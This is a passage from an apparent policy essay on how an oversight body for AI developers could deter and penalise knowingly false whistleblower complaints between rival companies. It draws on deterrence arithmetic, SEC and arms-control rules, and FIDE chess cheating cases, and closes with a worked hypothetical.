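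In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) present a mathematical model closer to a rival's position, in which an authority pays for reports and punishes false ones. Larger rewards persuade more insiders who fear retaliation to report, but they also tempt people to invent offences, so the penalty for lying has to rise with the reward. Both the reward and the penalty depend on courts being able to tell true reports from false ones. If courts often err, liars can expect to collect the reward and honest reporters have to fear the penalty. Buccirossi and his co-authors conclude that reward programmes won't work where courts are unreliable or the penalties for lying are mild.

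B's reward comes from the market, so the triage body can't directly set how large it is. The body can still make lying less profitable, easier to detect and more heavily penalised.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a lie would earn B a gain G, the triage body has a probability q of catching it, and the penalty is F. The lie doesn't pay if q × F is greater than G, which means:

F > G / q

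| B's gain from the lie | Chance of catching B | Penalty needed to deter B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | More than $200 million |
| $10 million | 50% | More than $20 million |
| $1 million | 5% | More than $20 million |
| $1 million | 50% | More than $2 million |

Raising the chance of detection from 5 to 50 per cent cuts the necessary penalty by nine tenths. Reducing B's gain by nine tenths has the same effect. If a report leads only to a check of A's logs while A's launch goes ahead, B may gain $1 million instead of $10 million. The formula assumes that B calculates calmly and cares only about money, but some managers will be overconfident or afraid of scandal.

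A smaller developer might not be able to pay a $200 million penalty, and staff might hesitate to make a finding that could ruin a company. The penalty would also put honest complainants at risk. If staff wrongly treat 1 in 100 honest but failed complaints as lies, each honest but failed complaint carries an expected cost of $2 million, compared with $200,000 under a $20 million penalty.

To catch more lies, staff need access to B's records as well as A's. A's logs can show that a claim was false, but the evidence that B knew this is in B's drafts and messages. The founding agreement should require companies to keep for two years everything they used to prepare a complaint, and to hand it over if an outside referee finds good reason to suspect a lie.

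People at B may also know about the lie. A false accusation would breach the founding agreement, so they could report it like any other breach. Competition authorities encourage confessions by offering leniency to cartel members who report the cartel. The triage body could likewise spare an employee who took part in a company's lie and admits it before its staff find out.

### Penalising the person or the company

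A fine on the employee alone achieves little if B organised the lie. B could pay Spain's maximum fine of €300,000 on the employee's behalf and keep almost all of a $10 million gain. Managers could also give forged documents to an employee who believes they are real, in which case the employee hasn't lied. Penalties should therefore fall on anyone who knew the report was false.

| Penalty | A person who lied alone | A company that organised the lie |
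|---|---|---|
| Costs | None, unless a court orders compensation | All of the accused's and the triage body's costs |
| Filing rights | Staff act on the person's later reports only if other evidence supports them | The company loses a complainant's privileges for two years |
| Publication | The finding, without the person's name | The finding, with the company's name |
| Fine | None from the triage body | Enough to cancel the expected gain, taken from the money the company deposited in advance |

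The SEC has a useful way of limiting filing rights. Since 2020, it has been able to permanently bar people from its award programme if they file three frivolous award applications. It first used this power in 2021, against two people who had each filed many such applications. A frivolous application needn't contain a lie, since many come from people claiming credit for cases they had nothing to do with. People who are barred can no longer receive awards, but they can still send the SEC tips.

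Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, if the Executive Council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the accusing state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that state's rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council. It doesn't have to prove that the state lied. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council considers only whether a state that abused its right to request inspections should bear some of the cost. There has not yet been an occasion to use either set of sanctions.

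Completely suspending B's right to accuse would benefit A, because with only five developers, B may be the company best placed to notice A's next breach. Staff should keep reading B's reports, but B could lose its right to receive updates and to challenge a dismissal. Staff would also give its reports less weight. If they cut the likelihood ratio for B's reports from 5 to 1.5, a report would raise the estimated chance of a breach from 5 per cent to only about 7 per cent, instead of 21.

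### Cheating accusations in chess

Chess is a useful precedent, though not evidence about AI developers, because players compete for the same prizes and often accuse each other in public. At the 2015 European women's championship, a group of players signed letters voicing suspicion of Mihaela Sandu, a Romanian player who had started unexpectedly well. No evidence of cheating emerged, and the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, later sanctioned several of the signatories.

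FIDE treated Magnus Carlsen more leniently. In 2022 Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. FIDE's commission fined Carlsen €10,000 in 2023 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation. Niemann had admitted to cheating in online games when he was younger, which gave Carlsen some grounds for suspicion, even though nobody proved that Niemann had cheated in their game.

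In a long public campaign, former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik repeatedly questioned other players' online results, often using statistics. In November 2025, FIDE's management board filed an ethics complaint over his statements about the grandmasters David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky. Naroditsky had died the month before. Kramnik denied wrongdoing. The complaint alleged harassment and insults to the players' dignity, so FIDE didn't have to show that he disbelieved his own accusations.

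FIDE's approach suggests penalising companies for how they make accusations, which is much easier to prove than what they believed. The rule against leaking complaints already does some of this for AI developers. B could also owe costs if it presented a rumour as established fact, but it should owe nothing if it sent the rumour in confidence and labelled it as one.

### The risk of silencing honest reporters

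Any penalty, however narrow, will deter some honest people from reporting. An insider at A probably has no lawyer, can't be sure they have understood everything, and may notice the penalty before noticing that it applies only to knowingly false reports. The directive's recitals say that penalties should be proportionate so that they don't deter potential whistleblowers.

In an earlier example, each of the dozen people at A who knew about the tests had a 10 per cent chance of reporting, which gave a 72 per cent chance of at least one report. If a stern warning on the form lowered each person's chance to 7 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall to 58 per cent. The warning would make reports less likely in every case, including the great majority in which nobody meant to lie.

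The table includes no fine for individuals because a story that one person invents alone will usually fail the first check of A's logs, and people who lie to public authorities already face national penalties. Companies, by contrast, have lawyers who can check a complaint before it goes out, and they stand to gain far more from a lie.

Individuals would still risk losing confidentiality, and this penalty also needs limits because disclosing a name to A can't be undone. The identity custodian should release a reporter's name only after an outside referee has upheld the finding that the reporter lied, and only if A needs the name to claim compensation. A shouldn't be able to demand an inquiry into every reporter whose allegation fails, because it would use the threat to frighten its own staff. Only the triage body should open such inquiries, and staff who didn't work on the original case should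 carry them out.

Reporters also need an easy way to state their doubts. If the form asks them to mark each statement as "I saw this", "someone told me" or "I'm guessing", an employee who correctly labels hearsay hasn't lied, even if the story is false. Anyone who corrects a statement before staff discover it was false should face no penalty.

Retaliation should carry a heavier penalty than knowingly false reporting, since it silences more people. In Irish law, the maximum fine for penalising a whistleblower is €250,000, two and a half times the maximum for a knowingly false report. Bigus and Momsen complain that Germany's €50,000 fine for punishing whistleblowers is "peanuts" to a large company.

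### Two endings for the case of A and B

Suppose A's logs confirm that 40 engineers used the new model from 6 to 11 March, but every session matches a scheduled test. The employee had told staff, in answer to a question, that the engineers were writing product code, which was false. Staff ask the friend at A, who says they saw the engineers open the code of one of A's products and assumed the engineers were working on it, when in fact the tests used that code.

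The friend jumped to a conclusion, and the employee passed it on, accurately described as second-hand. Neither knew the allegation was false, so staff penalise nobody, mark it as disproved and keep both names confidential. The employee's shares in B and the friend's job offer make no difference, because both disclosed what the form asked for.

In the other ending, the logs are the same, but an engineer at B tells the triage body that B's policy team helped with the employee's answer. The referee orders B to hand over its messages, which show that the friend had told the employee the engineers were running tests. A policy manager replied that "product code" would get a faster response, and the employee sent that answer. Staff are 99 per cent sure that the statement was false and 97 per cent sure that, if so, both people at B knew. The probability of a deliberate lie is therefore about 96 per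 cent, which is enough for a finding.

B has to pay A's costs and the triage body's. If staff estimate that B stood to gain $1 million and that they would catch half of such schemes, the fine should be above $2 million. The triage body publishes its finding with B's name, and B loses its privileges as a complainant for two years. B's attempt to hide its role by using an employee is a separate breach.

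The employee loses the founding agreement's protection, but A learns the employee's name only if A claims compensation and the referee upholds the finding. If the employee had admitted the lie before the engineer came forward, the triage body would not have penalised them. The engineer gets the same protection from B as any other insider. The friend told the truth throughout, so the published finding doesn't mention that B had a source at A.
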